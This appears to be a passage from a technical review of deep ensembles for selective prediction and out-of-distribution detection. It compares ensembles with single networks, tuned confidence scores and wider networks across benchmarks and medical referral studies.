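On ImageNet, the deep ensemble had the lowest AURC (the error rate on accepted images, averaged over all coverages) of all the methods, at 6.5% compared with 7.3% for the single network. The results hardly varied over three runs, so the gap is real, but it is only about a tenth of the single network's AURC. Only six of the 23 alternatives beat the single network, and 15 did worse. Hofman and colleagues therefore call the single network highly competitive for selective prediction.

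On CIFAR-10, the ensemble more than halved the AURC. The gain may have been larger than on ImageNet because each CIFAR-10 member started from its own random weights, while the ImageNet members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. Lion and colleagues' experiments suggest that a shared start can remove much of an ensemble's benefit. The ImageNet comparison may therefore underestimate the benefit of an ensemble of ten networks trained separately from scratch. Training took about 3 hours for a single network and 25 hours for an ensemble here, and training ten networks from scratch would take far longer.

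The two cheaper ensembles did worse than the single network on ImageNet. A SubEnsemble shares one network body and trains only ten separate final layers. A BatchEnsemble shares a weight matrix W and gives each member m two small vectors, r and s, which rescale it:

$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^{\top})$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Such members differ much less than separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the SubEnsemble's disagreement score separated familiar from unfamiliar images no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 50%.

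The SubEnsemble's poor AURC on ImageNet was largely due to its rejection score. When Hofman and colleagues replaced predictive entropy with averaged confidence, the SubEnsemble's AURC fell from 0.098 to 0.075, close to the single network's. The same change made little difference to the deep ensemble, whose AURC rose slightly from 0.0655 to 0.0676.

The deep ensemble's AUROC was about 4 points higher than the single network's on far out-of-distribution images, but less than a point higher on near ones. The credal wrapper used the same ten trained networks but did better on both kinds. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, then measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. The disagreement score evidently doesn't use all of the members' information about unfamiliar images. On familiar images, however, the credal wrapper's ranking had a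 higher (worse) AURC than the ordinary ensemble's.

Pugnana and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they gave their classifiers images of random noise, which an ideal method would reject entirely. Averaged over the seven coverage targets, the entropy-based ensemble accepted 22% of these images and ENS+SR accepted 35%, the two lowest rates among 16 methods. The entropy-based ensemble had been the weaker of the two on familiar data.

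Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model selects which examples people label next. They conclude that deep ensembles are consistently among the best methods across all three tasks, but their active learning results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy averaged 84.3% over the labelling rounds, compared with 81.5% for a single network that selected examples where its top two classes were closest. But on one of two tabular datasets, the ensemble reached at most 85.7%, while the single network reached 89.0% with the same selection rule and 87.5% with random selection.

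### Fewer errors or a better ranking?

AURC combines accuracy and ranking, so a lower value does not show which has improved. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give the example of two classifiers that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who can ignore most shares should prefer B, because it makes no errors at any coverage up to 40%, while A is wrong on 5% of its answers at every coverage. Yet A has the better AURC, at 0.05 compared with 0.23 for B. Error-detection AUROC ranks B higher, at 100% compared with 50% for A.

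E-AURC also favours B, but it still depends partly on accuracy. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, correct for this by dividing E-AURC by its value for a random ranking:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{r - \text{AURC}^*}$$

Here r is the error rate and AURC* is the AURC of a perfect ranking. The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy.

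Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report the numbers needed to separate the two gains. They trained two compact image networks to label cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then averaged the networks' probabilities. Because the networks had different architectures, this was not strictly a deep ensemble. They used five-fold cross-validation on 917 images, testing each image once with networks that had not trained on it. The first two rows below are their results, and the other rows are derived from them.

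| | Better single network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3.38% | 2.73% |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC of a perfect ranking | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| E-AURC | 0.0039 | 0.0018 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.118 | 0.068 |

The ensemble halved the AURC. If the single network had the ensemble's error rate but kept its own normalised AURC of 0.118, its AURC would be 0.0004 + 0.118 × (0.0273 − 0.0004), or about 0.0036. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for the drop from 0.0045 to 0.0036, about 40% of the improvement, and better ranking accounts for the other 60%. Measured by E-AURC alone, ranking would account for about 90%, because E-AURC subtracts only the perfect ranking's AURC, which changed little.

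These shares are rough, since each fold had only five or six errors. The ensemble's AURC was lower in all five folds (p = 0.028), but its accuracy advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Albzour and Lam also pooled predictions from all folds and found that the ensemble made no errors until coverage reached 72.8%, compared with 18.3% for the single network. This comparison is much less reliable because a single confident error determines each figure. Pooling also mixes confidences from networks with different temperatures. It raised the single network's AURC to 0.0072 but hardly changed the ensemble's.

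The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells, which is the more dangerous error. It missed 14, compared with 10 for the single network, although it raised 11 false alarms instead of 21. AURC does not reflect this difference in harm because it weights both errors equally. If a missed abnormal cell is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the single network is the better choice at full coverage.

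The ensemble's confidence was also less accurate, with a calibration error of 3.4% against 2.5%, even though its ranking was better. Albzour and Lam had calibrated each network before averaging, and Rahaman and Thiery found that this tends to leave the average underconfident.

The larger comparisons differ on how much ensembles improve the ranking. On the multiclass tasks in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble's relative error was about 8% lower than the single network's both at 99% coverage, where ranking hardly matters, and at 70%. A much better ranking would have widened the gap at 70%, so most of the ensemble's lead on those tasks seems to come from accuracy. By contrast, Ding and colleagues' wide network had a much higher AURC than an equally accurate ensemble, and in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments ensembles came closest to a perfect ranking.

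### Tuning a single network's score

Some single networks rank their predictions badly for reasons that are easy to correct. Galil and colleagues measured 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found large differences in error detection that accuracy did not explain. EfficientNet-V2-XL, though large and accurate, had the worst error-detection AUROC, and its error rate on accepted images never fell below 5%, however many it rejected. The best, a vision transformer called ViT-L/16-384, had an AUROC of 88.5%. One vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy. Choosing a different network can therefore improve rejection without averaging several networks.

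In comparisons between pairs of otherwise identical networks, knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved AUROC more than any other training method tested. It usually helped even when the imitated network was much worse at ranking its own errors. Temperature scaling, applied after training, also usually improved AUROC, mainly for networks whose fitted temperature was below 1. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units, consistently made AUROC worse. Averaging is not enough to improve AUROC if the averaged predictions are worse than the original network's.

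Changing the softmax temperature can considerably change how predictions rank by confidence when there are many classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives its top class a logit of 6 on each of two photographs. On the first, the second-highest class has a logit of 2 and the other 998 have 0. On the second, the second-highest class has 5 and the others have −3. The top class leads the second-highest by much more on the first photograph, but its softmax probability there is only 0.29, compared with 0.67 on the second, because the 998 small probabilities add up. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.88, and the first photograph ranks higher.

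Cattelan and Silva tuned such scores for 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 labelled images for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. Instead of choosing the temperature that gave the best calibration, they chose the one with the lowest AURC. They also proposed a score that doesn't use the softmax:

$$\text{score} = \max_k \frac{z_k-\mu}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

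where μ is the mean of the logits z, and p is chosen on the tuning images. A large p makes the denominator depend mostly on the largest values, so the many small logits have little effect. With p = 5, the two photographs above score 0.999 and 0.916, which also puts the first one higher.

| Normalised AURC | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
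| With the temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| With the temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the new score reduced the normalised AURC by 62%. The network could then answer 55% of images with a 2% error rate, a rate it could not previously reach at any coverage. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the ordinary softmax score was already as good as any alternative. Cattelan and Silva can tell from the tuning images which case applies, so they keep the ordinary score wherever tuning brings no clear gain. Tuning helped 58 of the 84 classifiers, and their best score came close to its full benefit with fewer than 500 labelled images.

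The gains also held on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on the original images could maintain that accuracy on 78.7% of the new ones, compared with 76.2% using the ordinary score.

They found that the classifiers with the most to gain were generally underconfident. They suspect the cause is training methods that soften the labels, such as mixup and label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. This may help explain why temperature scaling changed so little in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, which used different networks, fewer classes and a temperature chosen for calibration.

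After tuning, accuracy almost entirely determined AURC across the 84 classifiers, with a rank correlation close to 1. If the same were true of ensembles, their lead over a tuned single network would come almost entirely from higher accuracy, and a more accurate single network could match it. Cattelan and Silva did not test ensembles because of the computation required, but cite other work suggesting that ensembles are simply better predictive models. However, the classifiers they tested ranged from AlexNet, an early image network, to far more accurate recent ones. Across such a wide range, the correlation could easily be close to 1 even if two equally accurate classifiers differed by 10% in AURC. That difference is about the size of the ensemble's whole lead on ImageNet in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark.

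That benchmark includes a single network with temperature scaling, but its temperature was chosen for calibration. On ImageNet, scaling raised the network's AURC from 0.073 to 0.086, further from the ensemble's 0.065. On CIFAR-10, it lowered AURC from 0.007 to 0.006, still twice the ensemble's. A fair test would tune both a single network and an ensemble of the same architecture for AURC, since tuning can improve an ensemble's score too.

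With only two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how a single network's predictions rank by confidence. In the Pap smear study, it therefore could not have improved the ranking as adding the second network did. However, Pugnana and colleagues found almost no average benefit from ensembles on binary tasks, so adding networks does not always improve the ranking.

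## Ensembles on shifted and unfamiliar data

A rejection threshold works as planned only while new inputs resemble the data used to set it. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 of its own scans and sets a confidence threshold of 0.9. The classifier accepts 800 scans and gets 16 of them wrong, a selective risk of 2%. The hospital then replaces its scanner. On the next 1,000 scans, confidence falls a little, so the classifier accepts only 700. But accuracy falls much more, and the classifier gets 70 of the 700 wrong, a selective risk of 10%.

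Without labels for the new scans, the hospital can see only that coverage has dropped. If it lowers the threshold to get back to 80% coverage, it will accept even more errors. With labels, it could raise the threshold until the risk returns to 2%, provided that errors still tend to have low confidence. If many errors on the new scans are among the most confident predictions, no threshold will bring the risk back down.

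### Corrupted images and other shifted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) established much of deep ensembles' reputation on shifted data. It compared ten-member ensembles with methods including an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, and variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over random draws from these ranges.

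For images, they trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and tested them on corrupted copies. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table gives the median calibration error across these versions and the error that a quarter of them exceeded.

| Calibration error | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
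|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| With temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased, but the ensembles declined the least and were also the most accurate on corrupted images. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although larger ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

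Temperature scaling helps less under shift because it applies the same correction to every input. An ensemble lowers its confidence only where its members disagree, and they can disagree more often on corrupted images. For example, if five members all give one of two classes a probability of 0.95 on a clear photograph, the average is 0.95. If two of them switch to the other class when the photograph is blurred, the average drops to 0.59. A single network that gives 0.95 to both photographs still has equal confidence in both after temperature scaling.

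Ovadia and colleagues found a similar pattern outside photography, with some exceptions. They simulated change in data on 37 million online advertisements by replacing category values at random. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of replacement, but dropout scored better above 60%. Temperature scaling gave a worse score than no correction. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, even though it was the least accurate method on unaltered digits.

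Ensembles can outperform other methods on unfamiliar data and still be too unreliable to use safely. In one test, classifiers trained on genetic sequences from ten classes of bacteria were given sequences from those classes and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

Most of these results concern calibration, so they don't show whether ensembles also rank errors better under shift. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) object in *Trust Issues* that artificial corruption may be a poor guide to real changes. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but list diversity and calibration under shift among the open problems.

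### Referring eye scans to a doctor

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers on real changes in data. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The classifiers label a photograph of the retina as showing sight-threatening disease or not, and send the photographs with the highest predictive entropy to a doctor. The researchers trained the classifiers on about 35,000 photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where clinics used different cameras. The table shows accuracy on the photographs not sent to a doctor.

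| Sent to a doctor | One network, US | Ensemble of three, US | One network, India | Ensemble of three, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 96.5% | 97.9% | 85.4% | 90.1% |

Without referral, the ensemble's accuracy was less than 3 points lower on the Indian photographs than on the US ones. But when it sent half of the photographs to a doctor, its error rate on the rest was 7.6% for the Indian photographs and 2.8% for the US ones. Sending 70% lowered the US error rate but raised the Indian one to 9.9%. This means the ensemble was wrong on about 10% of the Indian photographs it was most confident about (the top 30%), but on only about 4% of the next 20%. The standard errors are around one point, so the size of this reversal is uncertain. The single network did worse, with about as many errors in its most confident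 30% as in a random selection of the same size.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. The ensemble's ordinary AUROC for diagnosis, which measures how well the predicted probabilities separate diseased eyes from healthy ones, rose from 90.3% on US photographs to 94.2% on Indian ones. The rejection rate, the share of photographs sent to doctors, would probably have been lower on Indian photographs with a threshold set on US data, because a random Indian photograph had higher entropy than a random US one in only 41.7% of pairs.

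Tests on familiar data were also a poor guide to which method would be most accurate on unfamiliar data. When doctors took 70% of cases, an ensemble of three variational networks was less accurate than the deep ensemble on US photographs (96.7% against 97.9%) but more accurate on Indian photographs (94.0% against 90.1%).

In a second experiment, Band and colleagues changed the severity of the disease instead of the country. They trained networks on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe cases, so every error was a missed case of serious disease. Without referral, accuracy was 74.5% for the deep ensemble and 74.4% for the single network. With half of the photographs referred, the ensemble reached 89.8% and the single network 93.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. A single network with Monte Carlo dropout did much better, at 86.4%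 without referral and 99.5% with half referred.

A few labelled examples from the new setting can help even if the model isn't trained on them. When Band and colleagues tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate on a validation set that included Indian photographs, accuracy and referral both improved on the Indian test photographs.

Another possible response is to train on data from several places. Toure and Stephens (2026) did this in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, which pools three retinopathy collections, including the US and Indian ones. Their test photographs came from the same mixture, so the results do not measure performance after a shift. They looked instead for a rejection score that would catch the most dangerous errors, those in which the classifier calls an eye safe although it needs treatment. They start by dividing the disagreement score approximately among the classes:

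$$C_k = \frac{V_k}{2\bar p_k}$$

Here V_k is the variance of the members' probabilities for class k. The same variance counts ten times as much for a class with an average probability of 0.05 as for one at 0.5, so the common grades do not hide disagreement about a rare, serious one. Their best score for a five-member ensemble adds up the disagreement between safe and dangerous grades, counting only pairs where one probability tends to rise as the other falls.

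With this score, the ensemble labelled 22% of the accepted dangerous cases as safe, averaged over all coverage levels, compared with 35% with the ordinary disagreement score. At 80% coverage, the new score's figure was still 24%. Toure and Stephens did not report averaged confidence or predictive entropy for this ensemble. In their dropout experiment, entropy did far better than disagreement and came much closer to the new score (25% for entropy and 20% for the new score), so disagreement may be a weak baseline.

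### Inputs that the classifier should not answer

Disagreement can be more useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs than for ranking errors on familiar ones.

Toure and Stephens tested whether ensemble disagreement could identify unfamiliar patients in hospital records. They trained an ensemble of five networks to predict deaths among adults in intensive care, then used 5,357 newborn admissions as unfamiliar inputs. Newborns are a shifted population rather than a new class, because they too either survive or die. To prevent the scores from simply reflecting age and weight, they replaced the newborns' values for both with adult averages. Disagreement separated newborns from adults with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for maximum probability, but it still ranked about a quarter of newborn-adult pairs in the wrong order. This result comes from one trained ensemble. In five runs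 with Bayesian networks, the gap between the two scores was larger, at 0.802 against 0.688.

Large image classifiers can show the opposite pattern. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them against nine sets of unfamiliar images.

| AUROC | Average of nine sets | Similar ImageNet classes | Wildlife photographs |
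|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 86.0% | 78.2% | 89.6% |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 88.2% | 79.7% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 88.1% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Ensemble, disagreement score | 83.5% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Single network, energy | 88.6% | 76.0% | 90.8% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2% | 77.6% | 92.4% |

The disagreement score used five networks but did worse than the entropy of one, because each member was already uncertain about most of the unfamiliar images. That uncertainty limits how much the members can disagree. The ensemble's predictive entropy is at most ln K for K classes, so disagreement cannot exceed ln K minus the average member entropy. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.6 nats, for example, the disagreement score is at most 0.09 nats, but it can reach 0.69 nats when the members are confident.

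Disagreement did best on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images selected because a trained network classified them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that members are more confident on such images, which leaves them room to disagree. Disagreement is therefore most promising for unfamiliar inputs that single networks classify confidently but differently, and it adds little when those networks are already uncertain.

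Ensembles still beat single networks, even though disagreement between members is a poor score. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate detector of unfamiliar images. One member may miss an unusual texture that another detects, so diversity helps because averaging the members' scores evens out such mistakes.

This explanation led them to average a score designed for detection. Energy is calculated directly from the logits:

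$$\text{energy} = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of (12, 7) and (3, −2) give the same softmax probabilities because the two logits differ by 5 in both cases. But their energies are about −12 and −3, so the second input is scored as less familiar. Averaging energy over the ensemble gave the best overall result, although entropy did better on images from similar ImageNet classes.

### When all members extrapolate alike

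In an earlier study of intensive care, Ulmer and colleagues removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and tested whether uncertainty could identify the missing group. The methods reliably detected only newborns, who differed from the other patients on more features than any other group did. Every method, including deep ensembles, failed on the other groups.

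This can lead to confident errors. When Ulmer and colleagues left out emergency admissions, the classifiers predicted deaths in that group with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients overall. Yet the classifiers' uncertainty scores flagged emergency patients as unfamiliar barely better than chance.

A simpler test multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device might. A useful score should rise as the value becomes more extreme. But for most methods, including standard ensembles, detection got worse and fell well below chance, so the corrupted records were scored as more familiar than the real ones.

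An ensemble can become more confident far from the training data because its members' logits grow almost linearly there, which Heiss and colleagues also pointed out. Suppose three members have logits of t, 1.5t and 2t for the same class, where t is the distance from the decision boundary. At t = 1, their probabilities are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88, with an average of 0.81. At t = 5, all three exceed 0.99 and the average is 0.998, so the members barely disagree. The average would stay low only if a member's logit moved in the opposite direction. But the members learned from the same examples which direction corresponds to which class, so they often agree on it even where there were no data.

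An anchored ensemble pulls each member's weights toward a different random point during training, which keeps the members further apart. This variant was one of the few methods whose detection did not deteriorate on the rescaled measurements. However, it predicted deaths slightly less well than a standard ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.847 on one of the two hospital databases, and it did not reliably detect the missing patient groups either.

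### Training members for different shifts

Random seeds vary how the members learn from the data, but not which data matter to them. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each member a different assumption about how far future data might differ from the training set. Their method, CreDRO, calculates the loss of every example in a training batch and updates member i using only the hardest share:

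$$\delta_i = \delta_G + (1-\delta_G)\,\frac{i-1}{M-1}$$

With five members and the default δ_G of 0.5, the members train on the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch, so the last member trains in the ordinary way. Training on the hardest half approximates training for the worst reweighting of the data in which no example counts more than double. If difficult examples often come from small groups of patients, that member is trained for a hospital where such patients are up to twice as common.

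The probabilities that CreDRO's members give each class span a range, and all the class distributions that fit within these ranges form a credal set. CreDRO scores an input by how much the entropy can vary within this set, the same measure that the credal wrapper uses in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark.

Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against five sets of unfamiliar images. CreDRO's AUROC was 1.9 to 3.5 points higher than that of a standard ensemble that used disagreement as its score. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the standard ensemble had an AUROC of 90.6%. Adopting only CreDRO's score or only its training raised this to 91.6%, and adopting both raised it to 92.5%. CreDRO also classified CIFAR-10 more accurately, at 96.4% compared with 95.7%.

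It is less clear that the gain comes from preparing for different degrees of shift. Results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues raised δ_G from 0.5 to 0.9, even though at 0.9 every member trains on at least 90% of each batch, so the assumed shifts are nearly the same. They interpret this to mean that the method does not depend on careful tuning.

Concentrating on hard examples also risks concentrating on mislabeled ones. All of the hardest SVHN images that Ding and colleagues inspected had wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a five-member CreDRO ensemble's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 91.4% to 83.6%. A standard ensemble using the credal score was slightly lower on the same corrupted data, at 81.7%.

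Reweighting can only use exceptions in the training set. In the earlier example of rulers in photographs of malignant lesions, a malignant lesion without a ruler would have a high loss, so some members would give it more weight and might learn to rely less on rulers. If every malignant lesion had a ruler and no benign one did, reweighting could not separate the ruler from the disease.

Wang and colleagues also tested rejection under a real shift. They trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics that used one make of scanner, then tested them on images from two other clinics that used different makes. CreDRO had a better curve of accuracy against rejection rate than a standard deep ensemble, even after they adjusted for accuracy without rejection. An older credal ensemble became less accurate as it rejected more images. All three methods ranked images by epistemic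 uncertainty alone, so it is unclear whether CreDRO would also beat a standard ensemble that ranked them by averaged confidence.

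## The cost of several networks and ways to spend less at prediction time

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as a single network to train and to make each prediction, and it has M times as many weights to store. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) and *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) both describe this growth as linear in M. Training and prediction need not take M times as long, because no member needs another's output. With enough hardware, the members can train in parallel and process each input in parallel.

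| Cost | One member at a time | All members in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | M times | M times |
| Training time | M times | About that of one network |
| Stored weights | M times | M times |
| Computation per prediction | M times | M times |
| Delay per prediction | M times | Ideally that of one network |

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems*, measured the time, memory and battery use of ensembles of small networks that recognise a person's activity from a phone's motion sensors. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, three networks running one after another took 20.9 milliseconds and used 613 KB of memory. Ten took 68.5 milliseconds and used 2,046 KB, so each extra member added about 7 milliseconds and 205 KB. When the members ran in parallel on a mobile device, battery use and delay still rose with every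 added member.

Training is a bigger concern than prediction for a classifier that makes few predictions. If a hospital classifies 200 scans a day and each network needs a tenth of a second per scan, an ensemble of five spends less than two minutes a day on predictions. Prediction is the bigger concern for a phone that classifies sensor readings all day. Collecting the members from a single training run reduces training time, as Rabanser notes, and fitting an ensemble into one network reduces the number of weights. A smaller M reduces every requirement in the table.

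### How much each extra member adds

The first few members bring most of the benefit, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that, over all possible random seeds, a network's probability for the correct class of some input has mean μ and variance σ². The average of M independently trained members has the same mean, but its variance is only σ²/M. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, expand the logarithmic loss around μ and get

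$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln \bar p] \approx -\ln\mu + \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$$

The first term is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. The second is the loss that more members could still remove, and it halves whenever M doubles. For μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, the second term is 0.041 for a single network, 0.008 for five and 0.004 for ten. If the formula held exactly from the first member onward, M members would get a fraction 1 − 1/M of the greatest possible gain. Two members would get half of it, five would get 80%, ten would get 90% and twenty would get 95%.

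The formula is an approximation for large M, so Lobacheva and colleagues checked it on trained networks. They used two image architectures, VGG and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of many network widths they trained at least 64 VGGs or 12 WideResNets, and they grouped these into ensembles of different sizes. They then fitted the curve

$$\text{loss}(M) = c + b\,M^{a}$$

to the cross-entropy after temperature scaling. The curve fitted closely all the way from M = 1, with an exponent a slightly above the theoretical −1. The gains therefore arrive a little more slowly than the simple calculation suggests. With a = −0.9, for example, five members would achieve 77% of the possible gain and ten would achieve 87%.

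They applied the temperature before averaging. When they applied a fixed temperature after averaging, the loss sometimes rose as they added members. That can happen because averaging already makes the probabilities less extreme, and a high temperature then flattens them further.

Because the curve is regular, the loss of a large ensemble can also be forecast from the losses of smaller ones. Lobacheva and colleagues trained six networks, measured the loss of ensembles of one to four, and extrapolated. The forecast errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than the loss. That is accurate enough to show whether ensembling is worthwhile, but perhaps not whether to go from five members to ten, because on CIFAR-100 that step is likely to reduce the loss by less than a tenth.

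Other measures level off similarly. Averaged over the 16 combinations of dataset and architecture that Lee and colleagues tested, accuracy was 85.5% for one network, 87.8% for three and 88.9% for ten, so two thirds of the gain came from the first two added networks. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, the original experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also showed a clear improvement with five networks and little more beyond ten.

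Both results concern the quality of predictions. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) is more relevant to rejection because it measured how ensemble size affects the quality of uncertainty estimates. On a multiple-choice question task, four members estimated epistemic uncertainty about as well as ten. A second ensemble, used for aleatoric uncertainty, kept improving up to ten members. Five members is therefore a reasonable default for most rejection scores. Black and colleagues' vote test needs more, because five unanimous votes are too few to reach its usual significance level.

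### One larger network instead

Instead of an ensemble, one could use the same computation for a single network with more units or layers. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that such a network can provide the same benefits. They accept that an ensemble is better than its members, but ask whether it offers anything that an equally good single network lacks.

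Abe and colleagues first compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4, on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Since two models with the same average score could still do well on different images, they also measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. The correlation was lower with VGG-11 ensembles, about 0.6, but in every case the improvements were as similar as one would expect from two ensembles, or two single networks, of matched performance.

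Averaging the members' predictions lowers their average Brier score by exactly the variance of those predictions, summed over the classes. If a wider network improves on the same images, high variance seems to mark the inputs on which a larger network would do better. We would need separate evidence that it marks inputs unlike the training data, which is how it is usually interpreted.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between members helps detect unfamiliar data in a way that a single network cannot. They used 13 ensembles of five networks each, with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. If disagreement adds this ability, members should disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones even when their own uncertainty is the same for both. Members did disagree more on shifted images overall, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement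 was almost the same on familiar and shifted data. The differences were a few percent or too small to be statistically significant. The extra disagreement accompanied higher uncertainty in the individual members, which a single network could have shown.

Their last test measured robustness. They plotted the error rates of 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 against their error rates on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but takes its images from ImageNet. The points lay close to a straight line, so error on the familiar data predicted error on the shifted data. Ensembles of four lay on the same line, and trend lines fitted separately to ensembles and single networks differed by at most 1%. The ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. Ensembles also had no special advantage in log loss, Brier score or a measure of calibration, and mixing different architectures did not help. This is compatible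 with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles performed best on corrupted images, because an ensemble that does better than its members on familiar data also does better on shifted data, by about as much as the trend line predicts.

Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They think the choice between a single network and an ensemble should depend on practical matters such as the computing budget.

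Their argument has two gaps when applied to rejection. First, accuracy, log loss, the Brier score and calibration do not separately measure how well confidence ranks errors below correct predictions. Ding and colleagues' wide network had a much worse AURC than an equally accurate ensemble. Second, averages over many images can agree even when the order of individual images differs. The members may be equally unsure about two shifted images but disagree more on one of them, and an ensemble can use that difference to decide which to reject.

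The other gap is out-of-distribution inputs, since the shifted datasets all contained the classes from training. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) tested two families of ImageNet networks on images from unknown classes. Adding a second network to the ensemble reliably reduced the share of these images that the classifier accepted, but enlarging a single network did not. Larger EfficientNet networks were sometimes worse than smaller ones at rejecting unfamiliar plants.

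### Theory and equal budgets

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, support Abe and colleagues with a proof for a simpler model. A random-feature model computes D fixed random functions of the input and learns only how to weight them. If D is smaller than the number of training examples, averaging several models acts like regularisation and helps. If D is larger, each model can fit its training data exactly. Dern and colleagues proved that, without regularisation, an infinite ensemble of these larger models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a little regularisation the predictions are approximately the same, and finite ensembles come close to a single model with the same total number of features.

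In this setting, variance between members is the expected squared distance between a finite-width model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures how much a model would change if it were wider. Abe and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from their experiments. Ensembles of real neural networks on a house-price dataset showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Separately trained ordinary networks can learn different features, which is one of the main ways an ensemble might differ from a large network. The proof leaves this out because random-feature models do not learn their features.

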